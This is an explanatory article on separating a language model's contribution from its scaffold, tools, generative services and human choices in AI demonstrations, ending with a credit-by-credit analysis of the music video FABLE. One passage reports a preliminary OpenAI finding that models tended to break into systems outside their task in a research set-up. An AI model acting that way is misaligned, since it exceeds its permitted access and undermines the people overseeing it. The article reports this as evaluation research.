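# Separating what an AI model did from what its tools supplied in AI-generated demonstrations

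## What a demonstration shows, and what "unaided" can mean

A demonstration is a published output or recording that someone offers as evidence of what an AI model can do. It may be a film, a song, a working program, a mathematical proof or a completed game. The model is a trained network that turns an input into an output, and it usually does only part of the work. Other software gives it instructions and carries out its requests, outside services supply speech, music or pictures, and people write the prompts and pick the results. The public tends to see the finished work under the model's name.

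In July 2026 the venture capitalist Josh Wolfe posted about an animated video. In the post he named Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, along with a custom skill and image and voice APIs. A skill is a folder of instructions and files that someone prepares for a model in advance. An API is an interface through which one program requests work from another, in this case pictures and speech. Whoever wrote the headline about the post left out the skill and the APIs and wrote only that Claude had generated an animated video. Someone who read only the headline would naturally suppose that Claude had drawn the pictures and produced the voice.

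### The parts and their names

A language model on its own answers one input and stops. Asked to translate "good morning" into French, it returns "bonjour" and does nothing else. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, adds that the bare model has no memory between calls and no loop that lets it try again. Some models produce sound or pictures directly, which engineers call native output. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists text and images as inputs for all current Claude models, but only text as output. Those models probably postdate Wolfe's video, though it would be odd if an earlier Claude could produce speech and its successors could not.

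The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software around a model that gives it instructions, memory, tools and a loop to act in. One example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic writes in its product glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." This scaffold lets the model access a project's files, run any command the user could run in the terminal, access the web, and use any external services the user connects. Without tools, Claude can only respond with text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

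*MedicalHarness* (2026), an evaluation of models and scaffolds on medical tasks, defines a harness more exactly, as three procedures, h = (C_h, U_h, T_h). At step t, C_h builds the context c_t, which is everything the model receives as input. The model m returns a response drawn from its probability distribution π_m(· | c_t). U_h then executes the action in that response, collects the resulting observation o_t and updates the state, and T_h determines when to stop. The harness's work can include further calls to a model, for instance to summarise a long history before the next step. In that evaluation the same model handled those calls, so it did some of the work that the definition assigns to the harness.

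The terms "scaffolding" and "harness" have no settled usage. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and format that the model works from, and "harness" for the part that runs the loop. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) use a single term for both in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, arguing that the two do not stay separate because software keeps reassembling the instructions while the loop runs. The distinction matters little for judging a demonstration, since both lie outside the trained network.

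More importantly, the border between scaffold and model is blurred. Gertler and colleagues point out that developers train models with particular scaffolds. Anthropic publishes standard tool formats for common operations such as running shell commands, editing files and controlling a browser, and has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with exactly those formats. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, Claude therefore calls these tools more reliably than a custom tool that does the same job. Anyone who removes the familiar tools to isolate the model's own ability is testing it in a setting for which its developers prepared it less well.

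A tool call is a structured request that a model writes and other software carries out. To answer whether it is raining in Lima, the model outputs the name of a weather function and the word "Lima"; a program runs the function and puts the reply into the model's next input. A generative service is an outside model, reached over an API, that returns speech, music, images or video. A speech service takes a sentence and returns an audio file. The scaffold handles the weather function and the speech service in much the same way, by sending a request and receiving a result. But the weather function returns a fact, while the speech service returns audio with pacing and intonation that a second trained network produced.

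The system is the model together with its scaffold, its tools and any generative services behind those tools. For example, Claude Code running a Claude model with a speech service connected is one system, and replacing the speech service makes it a slightly different one. Wolfe's system included at least Claude, the custom skill, the software that ran them, and the image and voice services.

### Three claims in one headline

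The claim that Claude generated an animated video can mean that the model can make animated videos, that the system can, or that one such video was made on one occasion. Wolfe's video proves the last of these. It is also decent evidence about the system, as long as the system is described as including the skill and the services. Taken literally, the claim is false of the model, because Claude produced text, not video. Whatever Claude contributed reached the video through text, which could include narration, descriptions for the image service and code that joined the pieces. Anyone who wants to credit the model has to find out which of these it wrote and how good they were.

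A claim about a model can differ greatly from a claim about the system it runs in, even when no second generative model is involved. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison in which the same model received the same prompt in two scaffolds. Running as a single agent (a model acting in a loop), it took 20 minutes and $9 and produced a broken game. With a fuller scaffold of several agents, it took 6 hours and $200 and produced a working one. Two people who each saw only one of the games would reach opposite conclusions about whether the model can build it, though both would have seen the model's work combined with its scaffold's. The scaffold's design may not explain the whole gap, because the budgets differed more than twentyfold, and one game from each scaffold is weak evidence for any general conclusion.

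Then there is the matter of luck. Model outputs vary from run to run, so evaluators repeat each task, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes two ways of counting. The measure pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

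pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Suppose a system produces a watchable video one time in ten. A person who runs it twenty times has an 88% chance of getting at least one, but the chance that three runs in a row all succeed is one in a thousand. Even a system that succeeds three times in four has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The posted video may look the same in each case, so a viewer who does not know how many attempts preceded it learns little more than that the system's success rate is above zero.

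One success is sometimes enough. A correct proof is still correct, and an enjoyable film still enjoyable, however many failed attempts came before it. The number of attempts matters when someone uses the film to predict what the next user will get.

*MedicalHarness* similarly divides the variation in benchmark scores into parts due to the model, the harness, repeated runs, and the interaction between model and harness, meaning effects that appear only with particular pairings of the two. This requires many runs with several models in several harnesses. A posted video can't be analyzed this way because it shows only one run, chosen for posting, of one model in one harness.

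### Six grades of "unaided"

The word "unaided" has no fixed meaning when applied to a system of this kind. Its possible meanings fall into a rough order by the kinds of help they allow, and each grade below also allows everything above it.

1. Text from the model alone. The model receives a prompt and returns words or code, which no software runs. A poem or a written proof can qualify. Wolfe's video cannot, and the skill alone would rule it out: Anthropic makes skills available only to users who have switched on code execution, according to its *Skills overview*.

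2. The model plus running its own code. The scaffold executes a program that the model wrote and returns the result, so that the model can correct it. Pictures or sound that such a program computes are code synthesis, for example a ball that bounces because the program works out its position for every frame. An animation could count as unaided in this sense. Wolfe's does not, since its images and voice came through APIs.

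3. Ordinary software and libraries as well. A library is ready-made code that other people wrote, such as Remotion, which turns code into video. This software holds a great deal of human labour, though it does not usually invent the content. The line between this grade and the last is thin, because hardly any useful program runs without a library. The Wolfe video still falls outside.

4. Search as well. The model can now draw on web pages for facts, for existing pictures or for somebody else's solution. None of this changes the verdict on Wolfe's video, because finding a picture or a recording is different from having another model generate one.

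5. Other generative models as well. Here the pictures and the voice become admissible, and the video qualifies for the first time, on the condition that the custom skill brought in no choices of a human author.

6. Human choices as well. People may write detailed instructions, prepare a skill, choose among versions and edit. The video qualifies without any condition. So would almost anything else in which a model took part, and by this point "unaided" has stopped excluding much.

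The custom skill makes it hard to decide which of the last two grades fits the video. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the simplest skill is a directory with one file of instructions. The scaffold gives the model the skill's name and description at the start, and the model loads the full instructions when a task seems to call for them. But a skill can also contain finished programs. Anthropic's skill for PDF documents includes a prewritten script that extracts every form field from a file, and Claude can run the script without reading it. When a script like this does the difficult step, the credit for that step belongs to whoever wrote the script.

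A skill can also supply design taste. The *ep 03 field notes*, on a live-streamed session with Alan Nichol, describe a skill that Nichol uses to make product videos with a coding agent. The skill contains none of Remotion's syntax, because Claude already writes that fluently. It contains layout modes, safe areas of the canvas, minimum font sizes and easing functions, which control how a movement speeds up and slows down. Nichol could type one short prompt in front of an audience and get a video full of design decisions he had made earlier, so anyone who looked only at the prompt would underestimate his contribution.

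This is a different skill from Wolfe's, so it would be wrong to read Nichol's habits into Wolfe's video. Calling a skill "custom" also doesn't establish who wrote it. Anthropic advises users to have Claude record its own successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill, and any choices recorded that way are partly the model's. Placing the video between the last two grades would require the contents of the skill and some history of how they got there.

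The order of the grades is imperfect. Human choice is at the bottom of the list, but it is present at every grade, since even a plain text answer follows a prompt that somebody wrote. The list also ranks kinds of help, which is a poor guide to how much help the model had. In a mathematics demonstration, a search that found a published proof would supply the entire result, while an image service that illustrated the write-up would supply only decoration, yet the illustrated proof would rank as having had more help.

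Which of the six meanings of "unaided" is right depends on what a person wants to know. Measuring progress in training requires keeping outside help small, or identical for every model, because otherwise an improved speech service will be mistaken for an improved Claude. Judging the value of a product requires counting the whole system, since that is what the customer will run. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, observe that people read the same benchmark score as a fact about a model, as a measure of the field's progress and as a fact about a deployed agent. They consider only the last reading well defined, though others may dispute this. Assessing risk requires the grade that allows the most help, because a capable misuser can add any tool or helper within reach. It also requires serious elicitation, which is the effort to bring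 out the best a model can do through prompts, tools and scaffolds. A scaffold can also hold a model back. Gertler and colleagues relay a preliminary result from OpenAI, in which its models' measured tendency to break into systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold under a production scaffold and its instructions, compared with the company's research set-up. The figure applies to one evaluation, but an assessor who had tested only the production version there could easily have missed the behaviour.

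## Three ways a language model produces sound and pictures

The voice in Wolfe's video came through an API, but a spoken or sung line credited to a language model can be produced in other ways, and the model's share of the work differs greatly between them. For the made-up line "The tide is out," a model with native output can produce the recording itself, shaping every moment of the sound. A model that outputs only text can write a program that computes the sound, which is code synthesis and requires the model to express a voice as arithmetic. It can also write a tool call that has a generative service voice the line, and then it needs to supply only the four words and the name of a voice.

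### Native output

OpenAI's *gpt-audio* describes a model with native output that takes in text and audio and can return both. OpenAI charges for it partly by the audio token, a small unit of sound. The model outputs these tokens in sequence, much as a text model outputs pieces of words. Such a model produces the words and their delivery together, including pitch, pace and a laugh mid-sentence.

ChatGPT's first Voice Mode was instead a chain of three models, according to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024). One transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply to the transcript, and a third converted the reply to speech. With GPT-4, the average delay was 5.4 seconds. Because GPT-4 received and produced only text, it had no access to the user's tone of voice or the noise in the room, and it could not laugh or sing. ChatGPT's pictures also came from a separate model, DALL-E 3.

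GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, handled text, images and audio in a single network and cut the average delay to about a third of a second. The announcement included pictures the model had generated, among them a robot's typewritten journal that gained a second entry from one picture to the next. But OpenAI released only the text output at first, so for a while people who selected GPT-4o in ChatGPT still got voice and pictures from the older, separate models. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out at the time that users could tell this only if they already knew the names of all the parts and why OpenAI would demonstrate features that it then left out. OpenAI opened GPT-4o's audio to outside developers that October (*Introducing the Realtime API*, 2024).

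A native voice model can fail in ways that a chain of models cannot. GPT-Live, OpenAI's voice model of 2026, listens and speaks at the same time, so it has to judge whether a voice in the room is addressing it. Agora, a company that sells real-time audio services, tested it in a noisy room where nobody was talking to it. GPT-Live answered the background voices in 4 of 30 ten-second windows, while ChatGPT's older voice modes stayed silent. GPT-Live was much better at ignoring false interruptions, though. It reacted to 1 of 60, compared with 22 for the previous mode. These are small samples from a vendor, but the failure makes sense for a model with no separate component that controls when it speaks. Native speech is also harder to correct. In a chain, a developer can fix the text before it is turned into speech, whereas a native model that garbles a name usually has to generate the speech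 again.

Even when a model produces speech natively, a different model may have worked out what it says. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that GPT-Live passes searches and harder reasoning to a stronger model, such as GPT-5.5, and keeps the conversation going until it can speak the result. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents*, developers can also connect a backend model from any provider. A brilliant answer spoken by GPT-Live in a recording could therefore have come from another company's model, such as Claude.

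A single speaking model and a chain of several models can look the same from the outside. Hugging Face built a voice service that exchanges the same kinds of messages with an app as the Realtime API, OpenAI's interface for live speech. The service uses a chain of four models, which detect speech, transcribe it, write a reply and voice the reply. Because the messages describe only what the app sends and receives, anyone who wants to know what produced the reply has to check the maker's documentation.

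### Which current models can speak or draw

Claude Fable 5.2, like every current Claude model in Anthropic's overview, outputs only text, so it cannot natively speak, sing or draw.

OpenAI's leading text models are in the same position. OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists text and images as input and text as output, and marks speech generation as unsupported. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory's entry on the successor, lists the same inputs and output and adds that the model does not support audio or video. The directory is a secondary source, but it is consistent with OpenAI's voice guide, whose sample code for a "chained voice pipeline" puts GPT-6.2 Astra between a speech recogniser and a speech generator. The first Voice Mode used the same three-part design, which OpenAI still recommends to developers who want to inspect the text or replace one stage at a time.

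The GPT-6 Astra page is also easy to misread. OpenAI marks image generation "Not supported" in the list of endpoints, which are the addresses for direct requests, and "Supported" in the list of tools. Both entries are correct, because the model cannot generate images itself but can call a tool that does. A user who sees a picture appear in the reply has little reason to suspect that a separate tool made it.

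OpenAI has separate models for speech and images. endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a table of release dates, lists GPT-6.2 Astra, the voice model GPT-Live-1.1 and the image model GPT-Image-2.6 as separate releases, all from November 2026. gpt-realtime-2.1 holds speech-to-speech conversations and can call functions, according to OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*. So although GPT-4o brought speech and pictures into one network, a developer who wants OpenAI's strongest reasoning together with a voice has to combine models again. Their knowledge cutoffs can be years apart. The cutoff for gpt-audio, an older audio model, is October 2023, and the cutoff for GPT-6 Astra is April 2026.

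It is less clear what Google's Gemini 4 outputs natively. *AI Model Tracker*, a third-party comparison, describes the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro as accepting text, images, video and audio, which is more than Claude or GPT-6 Astra accepts. But a model that accepts audio can't necessarily generate it, so the entry does not settle the question.

So a song credited to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra got its sound from a program, another model or a person. "ChatGPT sang this" is a different claim, because ChatGPT is a product that includes a native voice model.

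### Sound and pictures from code

In code synthesis, whoever writes the program has to specify everything as numbers, including the pitch and length of each note, the shape of each wave, and the position of every line in every frame.

Gene Kogan's *Player Computer* (2026) is a set of 32 short music videos. A single Python file produces each one, drawing every frame and synthesising every sound. A standard utility called ffmpeg then joins the frames and audio into a video. Kogan describes the project as a homage to the player piano and publishes the code as the artwork.

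One of the videos, Kogan's *Night Shift* (2026), is a 67-second jazz-hop track about people who label training data through the night. The file contains no recording of a drum. For the kick drum it computes a sine wave whose frequency, by default, falls according to

f(t) = 48 + (155 − 48)·e^(−30t) hertz,

where t is the time in seconds since the stroke. The tone starts at 155 hertz and has dropped to about 53 a tenth of a second later, which the ear takes as a thud. A very short burst of noise supplies the click of the beater. The bass, the electric piano and the hiss of old vinyl also come from formulas, and the pictures come from drawing commands, about 1,600 frames of them at 24 per second.

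The singing is a borderline case. The script passes each line of the lyrics to `say`, a command built into Apple's computers that reads text aloud. For the chorus, it then runs the speech through a vocoder, which splits the speech into 26 frequency bands, measures how loud each band is from moment to moment, and applies those changes to a buzzing tone that follows the melody. The tune comes from Kogan's code, but the vowels and consonants come from a voice that Apple made. The voice was already on the computer, like an ordinary library, but it turns written words into a performance that the code does not specify, as a speech service does.

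Kogan's script makes it fairly easy to see how much the borrowed voice matters. On a computer without `say`, the script looks for another speech program, so two people who run the same file on different machines can get different singers. A comment in the code describes a film with another voice as "a different performance of the same score", which seems right. If there is no speech program, the script leaves a timed silence in place of each line while the drums and pictures continue.

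*Player Computer* is good evidence of what code can produce, so a polished music video may not have needed an image or music service. It doesn't show that a language model can write such a file, because Kogan's description and the file's opening notes name no AI model as its author. They do invite "you (or your agent)" to make variations. The file's comments also refer to a numbered aesthetic rule against raw blasts of noise, so somebody had apparently written down a set of standards beforehand.

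The link to a language model is clearer in Reitz's *Interpretations* (2026), an album in which every track is a Python script. Reitz uses no samples or recordings, and computes even the sitars and singing bowls from mathematical models of the instruments. The code's change history lists Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, so Claude took part, but the history doesn't show who wrote a particular melody. Reitz describes balancing writing every note by hand with generating parts using the library's pattern tools. Running a script again produces exactly the same output, which listeners can't count on from a music service. Shortly before the album's release, Reitz thought the mixes still needed work.

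Claude had more freedom in Claude Composer, an experiment from February 2026 whose creator claimed to have no artistic talent and wondered whether Claude Code had any. Claude wrote Python that built songs out of sine waves. Many people who discussed the songs online thought they were bad, though a few found them strange in a promising way. One reader tried the same method with a DeepSeek model and let it install a text-to-speech program. The model produced an emo song with double-tracked vocals, meaning two layered takes of the same part. This is a single anecdote, but it separates the model's contribution from the tool's unusually well. The speech program produced the sound of the voice, and the idea of doubling it presumably came from the DeepSeek model.

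The main weakness of code synthesis is the human voice. A singer's throat and mouth reshape the sound many times a second, and those changes are harder to write by hand than a falling sine wave. rawgroundbeef's *cli-music*, a skill for making music this way, describes its output as "lo-fi synthesized electronic music", comparable to a basic synthesiser demo and without vocals. For professional tracks with singing, it refers the agent to other skills that call Suno or ElevenLabs, two companies whose models generate songs, or a music model that costs three cents a song on the hosting platform Replicate. ClaudSkills' *Code To Music* lists a different skill with the same restriction on vocals.

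The language model may contribute little to a track even when no outside model is used. The *cli-music* skill opens with a finished recipe for a 60-second piece, including the chord, the bass note, the drum and the final mix. An agent that copies the recipe and runs it has produced music by code synthesis, but rawgroundbeef made every musical choice. The skill later gives rules of composition, such as ending phrases on the root note and leaving rests in a melody. An agent that follows those rules to write something new deserves more of the credit, but a listener can't tell which choices came from the agent and which came from the skill.

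### One speech call, step by step

Calling a speech service asks much less of the language model. Suppose a user of Claude Code has connected ElevenLabs and types, "Have an old sailor tell us quietly that we can't launch the boat until evening." The scaffold has already put a description of the speech tool into the model's input, with the tool's name, its purpose and the fields that it accepts. The model might then write this request, which is invented and slightly simplified:

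```
{
  "tool":  "text_to_speech",                 <- language model's choice
  "text":  "[whispering] The tide is out.",  <- language model's choice
  "voice": "Old Harbour",                    <- language model's choice
  "model": "eleven_v3",                      <- language model's choice
  "speed": 0.9                               <- language model's choice
}
```

The language model chose every value in this request. It wrote the sentence itself and picked the voice and the speech model from options that ElevenLabs provides. The word in square brackets tells the speech model how to deliver the line. Workato's *ElevenLabs MCP server*, a guide to the connection, notes that such tags need a compatible speech model. If the user had typed out the exact line and asked for a whisper, the request would look the same, but the words and the whisper would be the user's choices.

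The rest happens outside the language model:

1. The scaffold reads the request, attaches the user's ElevenLabs sign-in and sends it over the internet.
2. ElevenLabs' speech model computes the audio. It determines how long the vowel in "tide" lasts, where the breath falls and what a whisper sounds like in that voice.
3. The audio comes back, as an MP3 file unless the request specified something else.
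4. The scaffold or a helper program saves the file. A version of the ElevenLabs server that people run on their own computers puts it on the desktop by default, according to setup notes from TypingMind, a chat application.
5. The language model receives a line of text with the file's name and location, and carries on.

A language model can contribute even less to music. It may send lyrics and a description such as "slow sea shanty, male voice, accordion", and the music model generates the melody, chords and performance. People often do much of the selecting as well. bitwize music's *Behind the Music* describes albums in which Claude Code helps with research and writing while Suno turns the lyrics into songs. A single track sometimes takes 10, 20 or more generations before the person running the project is satisfied.

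The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools. Without a standard, developers would have to write a separate connection between each assistant and each service. With MCP, the service runs a program called a server, which lists its tools and their fields in a common format. Any assistant that supports the standard can read the list and send requests. The protocol carries requests and results but doesn't generate anything, so the phrase "made with Claude and MCP" leaves out whatever produced the sound.

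ElevenLabs' first MCP server gave Claude and the code editor Cursor access to what ElevenLabs called its entire audio platform. *ElevenLabs MCP can now generate voice, music, images & video* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that the company added images and video in September 2026. Users can now reach more than 50 models through one connection from inside Claude, ChatGPT or Cursor. In Claude Code, they add it with a single command and a sign-in. They can then ask Claude for narration, a backing track and a video clip in one conversation, and could reasonably but wrongly conclude that Claude made them all.

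ElevenLabs advertises that the agent "picks the right models" for a brief and that a user can replace the voiceover, the music or a single shot and keep everything else. Some of the credit for picking a suitable model may belong to the language model, but it can also belong to a separate component. The same month, gen-ai.news reported that the video company Runway had introduced a router that sends each request to whichever generative model suits it best. When a router makes the choice, the language model's request may not name the model that generated the picture.

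A service call can fail with or without an error message. If the voice name doesn't exist or the sign-in has expired, the language model receives an error message as text, which it can read before trying again. If the old sailor sounds like a newsreader, the software records the call as successful and the file arrives as usual.

### Judging a song without hearing it

Claude and GPT-6 Astra do not take in audio, so when either directs a song this way, it has to judge the song from something other than the audio file.

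One substitute is a transcript. A speech recogniser turns the recording back into words, and the language model compares them with the words it asked for. This catches a missing line or a badly mangled name, but loses the same things GPT-4 lost in the first Voice Mode. A line gives the same transcript whether it is spoken in the tone of a newsreader or a tired sailor.

Software can also measure a track's length, its loudness and how much of its energy is in the bass. The recipe in *cli-music* ends with a check of this kind, but it reports only the duration, bit rate, sample rate, number of channels and file format, so a minute of static would pass. Better measurements catch real faults. For example, Kogan warns in comments that one careless division in the vocoder produces "a single enormous spike", which would stand out in any plot of the waveform. It is much harder to tell from measurements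 whether a chorus is moving.

The richest substitute is the notes themselves. MIDI is an old and widely used format that stores music as instructions: which note, when it starts, when it stops, how hard to strike it. It numbers the notes in semitones, with 69 for the A above middle C, and the frequency of note m is

f = 440 × 2^((m − 69)/12) hertz.

Note 62, for example, is the D at about 294 hertz. Once software has converted a MIDI file into a list of such numbers, a text model can read a melody as easily as it reads a table. It can find a wrong note in a chord, see that the second verse repeats the first, and move a late drum beat. It can also write in the format, and many language models compose this way.

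A MIDI file contains no sound. A synthesiser, a program with recordings of a piano, or a musician reading from a score may play the notes, and each adds a tone that the model neither chose in detail nor heard. The model's judgement is about the composition, since an out-of-tune piano or a singer who drowns out the strings doesn't change the notes in the file. If software extracted those notes from a recording, they may also contain extraction mistakes, and the model may "correct" a passage that was fine in the recording.

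Pictures are easier for a model to check than sound, because Claude and GPT-6 Astra accept images. A model can run an animation it has written, look at several frames, and move a title that covers a face. It can also inspect stills from a video, though it may miss a jerky movement between them. So when one of these models makes a music video, it may have seen and revised the images many times, but it has only read about the soundtrack.

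Claude cannot hear the song, so a person or another model has to listen to it. Often a person listens and types feedback such as "the drums are too loud", which can decide the final mix. A model that accepts audio, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, could also describe the song in text for Claude to act on. That description would be the other model's opinion of the music, and Claude could not check it against the recording.

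## One AI-made music video, part by part

Claude chose the song for the first version of FABLE, a four-minute music video from November 2026, without hearing any of the candidates. The film's credit reads "written, painted and directed by Claude Fable 5.2", followed by the names of its singer, Claudia, and of anabology, who commissioned it. FABLE is a fan film with no affiliation to Anthropic, so the credit is not Anthropic's claim about its own model. claudia.gallery's *Fable* (2026) documents the production in unusual detail, including the models, the number of takes, the prices and a complete first version that anabology rejected.

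Claudia is an AI character who looks like a human pop singer. On the night of her release, she reads aloud from a pop-up book of the stories she grew up on, and each story stands for a fear about AI. In the choruses, paper animals ask her the questions Red Riding Hood asks the wolf, and she answers from Grandma's bed.

### From a brief to a finished shot

The work began with a brief from anabology, who also approved the plan. Claude wrote the lyric, and Suno's v6-wild model turned it into fourteen recordings over three rounds.

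Claude also drew thirteen stage sets, which the site calls plates, in SVG, a text format that describes a picture as shapes with coordinates and colours. GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst, an OpenAI image model, rendered each plate as a spread in a pop-up book and again as a life-size set of paper and plywood. Seedance 2.5, a video model from ByteDance, then generated the shots of Claudia singing in those sets. According to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), the model accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as references for a clip of up to 30 seconds. FABLE's makers used Suno's lead vocal to time Claudia's performance.

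The edit followed the song as well. The song's stems, which are separate recordings of its voice and instruments, show when each line starts and ends. The makers put those timings in a table and used it to place 49 shots.

During the song's breakdown, the film switches to silhouettes in the style of Lotte Reiniger, who animated figures cut from card. Code drew and moved the silhouettes in this sequence, without a video model.

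A parts list is a record of which component or person supplied each element of a demonstration. FABLE's looks like this:

| Element | Supplied by | Quantity and list price |
|---|---|---|
| Brief, approval of the plan, one note, final choice of song | anabology, a person | |
| Lyric and plan | Claude Fable 5.2 | |
| Set plates | Claude's code | 13 plates |
| Silhouette film | Claude's code | 1 sequence |
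| Song and singing voice | Suno v6-wild | 14 takes |
| Stills | GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst | 61 stills, $7.93 |
| Moving shots | Seedance 2.5 | 84 takes through APIs, $202.23; 23 more in an app |
| Edit | Claude | 49 shots |

claudia.gallery puts the cost of the film at about $210, which is simply the two prices in the table added together. The total therefore leaves out Suno, the 23 takes from the app and whatever it cost to run Claude. Seedance accounts for 96% of it, at roughly $2.40 a take, compared with 13 cents for a still. Those shares are a poor guide to who contributed what, since the lyric and all of the code fall in the part that the total counts as free.

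Some software must have run Claude's code and sent its requests to the other models, but the table has no row for this scaffold because the site's summary of the production does not name one. Either a person or an agent controlling a browser could have operated the app that produced the 23 takes. If anabology did, the human share of the work was a little larger than the table suggests.

A bigger omission is the character, Claudia. FABLE is the tenth film about her in three months, and claudia.gallery's *Claudia, the character* specifies her face, hair, age and clothing in detail, with a description to paste into every prompt. Much of that detail came from earlier mistakes. For the first film, the makers had to regenerate twelve pictures because Midjourney, their image generator at the time, kept changing her ethnicity. For a later film, they checked her age in every picture before making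 a video from it, because Midjourney tended to make her look like a teenager.

FABLE uses no Midjourney images, but it started from an existing design sheet of Claudia, which GPT Image redrew. Claude made the first version from one brief in 5 hours and 8 minutes, which doesn't include the work on the character in the nine earlier films. Nichol's product videos also relied on earlier work, combining a short prompt with design decisions that Nichol had stored in a skill.

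### The credit, word by word

"Written" is the most accurate word in the credit. Claude wrote the lyric, and every line of it refers both to a nursery tale and to that week's news about AI. The tales are in the public domain, but human songwriters borrow them too. The main uncertainty is what the brief contained. If anabology proposed the storybook and the night of Claudia's release, part of the writing is theirs. If they requested only another Claudia video, nearly all of it is Claude's.

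"Painted" is true of the plates and the silhouettes if drawing in code counts as painting, but "designed" would be a better word for the sets. For those, viewers see GPT Image's version of Claude's plates, usually animated by Seedance. Zieminski (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 for Designers*, gave the same model seven design briefs on the day of its release. The model worked in code such as SVG, did best on anything that can be described with a grid, and produced no textures or brushwork. So the layout of a set in FABLE may well be Claude's, but the paper grain and lamplight almost certainly came from the image model.

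"Directed" is harder to judge, partly because the site uses the word inconsistently. The page that prints the credit also calls anabology "the director", and its footer credits anabology with directing all ten films. Claude handled the production, which covers most of what a film director decides. But anabology approved the plan before work began and used the power to reject the result. That is closer to the role of a producer or a client, although anabology also chose the lead vocal, which clients don't usually do. The credit is defensible if it means that Claude did most of the directing, but not if it means that nobody else had a say.

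The credit also names Claudia as the singer. Claudia is a character, and Suno's model generated the voice. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reported that Suno trained v6 on licensed music from Warner and on data from its own users, so the voice presumably draws on many human singers. The credit line doesn't mention Suno, GPT Image or Seedance, although the site lists all three just above it. Someone who reads only that line learns of one of the four models and sees anabology's name without a role.

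Other makers credit similar work differently. Krea (2026), a company that sells image and video tools, made a short film called ROCKET using Seedance 2.5 for every scene. It presents the film as its own, with a script by Ana de Alva, and mentions Claude only as the place where the prompts were written. ByteDance Seed credits the video model, introducing Seedance 2.5 with a short film "produced end-to-end by Seedance 2.5". In *How the work is made*, Claude Opus 4.7 takes credit for the subjects, prompts and sequence of six sets of photographs, and states that a separate image model "actually makes the pictures". A similar statement would have corrected most of what is wrong with "painted".

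These differences partly reflect the division of work, since Krea had a human scriptwriter and FABLE did not. But Claude wrote prompts for a video model in both productions, and it is credited as the author of one film and as equipment in the other. A credit is therefore weak evidence of how much a language model contributed, and could overstate or understate it.

### The wrong song

For the first version of FABLE, Claude chose a recording labelled S4a. anabology listened to the finished film and gave one piece of feedback, that it used the wrong song. According to claudia.gallery, Claude had picked the worst of the fourteen takes. anabology chose S4b by ear, and Claude remade the film in 3 hours and 1 minute. The new version kept only three shots from the first, none of them showing Claudia, because every shot of her singing was timed to the old vocal.

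S4a and S4b were a pair, which Suno apparently generated from the same request. If so, Claude's lyric and style description were identical for the worst take and the one anabology wanted, and the difference between them came from random variation in the music model. That model, v6-wild, is designed to vary more than most. Suno's *Introducing v6* describes it as "less predictable and more varied", and recommends the main v6 model to people who know what they want.

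The episode works as a small natural experiment because Claude and anabology picked from the same fourteen recordings, made with the same words and music model. Claude does not take in audio, so it had to rely on indirect evidence, while anabology could listen. The obvious explanation is that something important about the takes was audible but missing from the evidence Claude used.

However, anabology and Claude differ in taste as well as in hearing, so a model that could hear all fourteen takes might still have preferred S4a. To separate the two explanations, someone could give the recordings to a model that accepts audio and see which take it picks, or give anabology only the evidence that Claude had. If anabology then also chose S4a, the evidence would be at fault rather than Claude's taste.

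A third possibility is that Claude was unlucky. A random pick from fourteen takes would be the worst one about 7% of the time. That is low enough to suggest that Claude's criteria may have favored worse takes, but a single pick can't establish it. The ranking also seems to be one person's opinion, and that person had just watched a whole film set to S4a. Another listener might have ranked S4a in the middle. The site has published both versions of the video, so viewers can compare them.

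By contrast, anabology had no notes on the pictures in either version, and Claude can look at pictures. This fits the idea that Claude's choices are more dependable when it can perceive what it is choosing between. Zieminski found something similar on a smaller scale. The model wrote coordinates without seeing the result, and showing it one screenshot fixed most of the problems. Still, a lack of notes is weak evidence of quality, because anabology may have been delighted with the pictures or may have thought they were good enough not to bother with a third version.

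The phrase "one note" understates the human contribution. The note was only two words long, but it led to a new soundtrack and caused Claude to remake nearly every shot. Listening to fourteen songs of about four minutes each would take most of an hour, which is still short compared with the eight hours of production. The number of human interventions and the time they took are poor measures of how much they changed the film, so dividing the credit properly takes a more formal method.

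FABLE shows only that a system in which Claude did nearly everything produced a complete music video that its commissioner rejected, and that a person who could hear fixed the problem by choosing a different recording. One choice of one song isn't enough to conclude that Claude usually picks bad songs or that other language models would have done better.

### Choosing from fourteen takes

The other thirteen takes affect what we can conclude about Suno from the finished song. If 7% of v6-wild's takes were good, or about one in fourteen, the pass@k formula gives a 1 − 0.93^14 ≈ 64% chance that at least one of fourteen independent takes would be good. The 7% is only an illustration, because anabology may have found several of the takes acceptable, and even exactly one good take in fourteen would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about a third.

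The 64% chance of ending up with a good take applies only if the chooser can recognise one. A chooser with no useful information picks a good take 7% of the time, whether there are fourteen takes or a thousand. If Claude's indirect evidence about the songs was worthless, it had that same 7% chance during the first version. More takes could help FABLE only once somebody listened to them.

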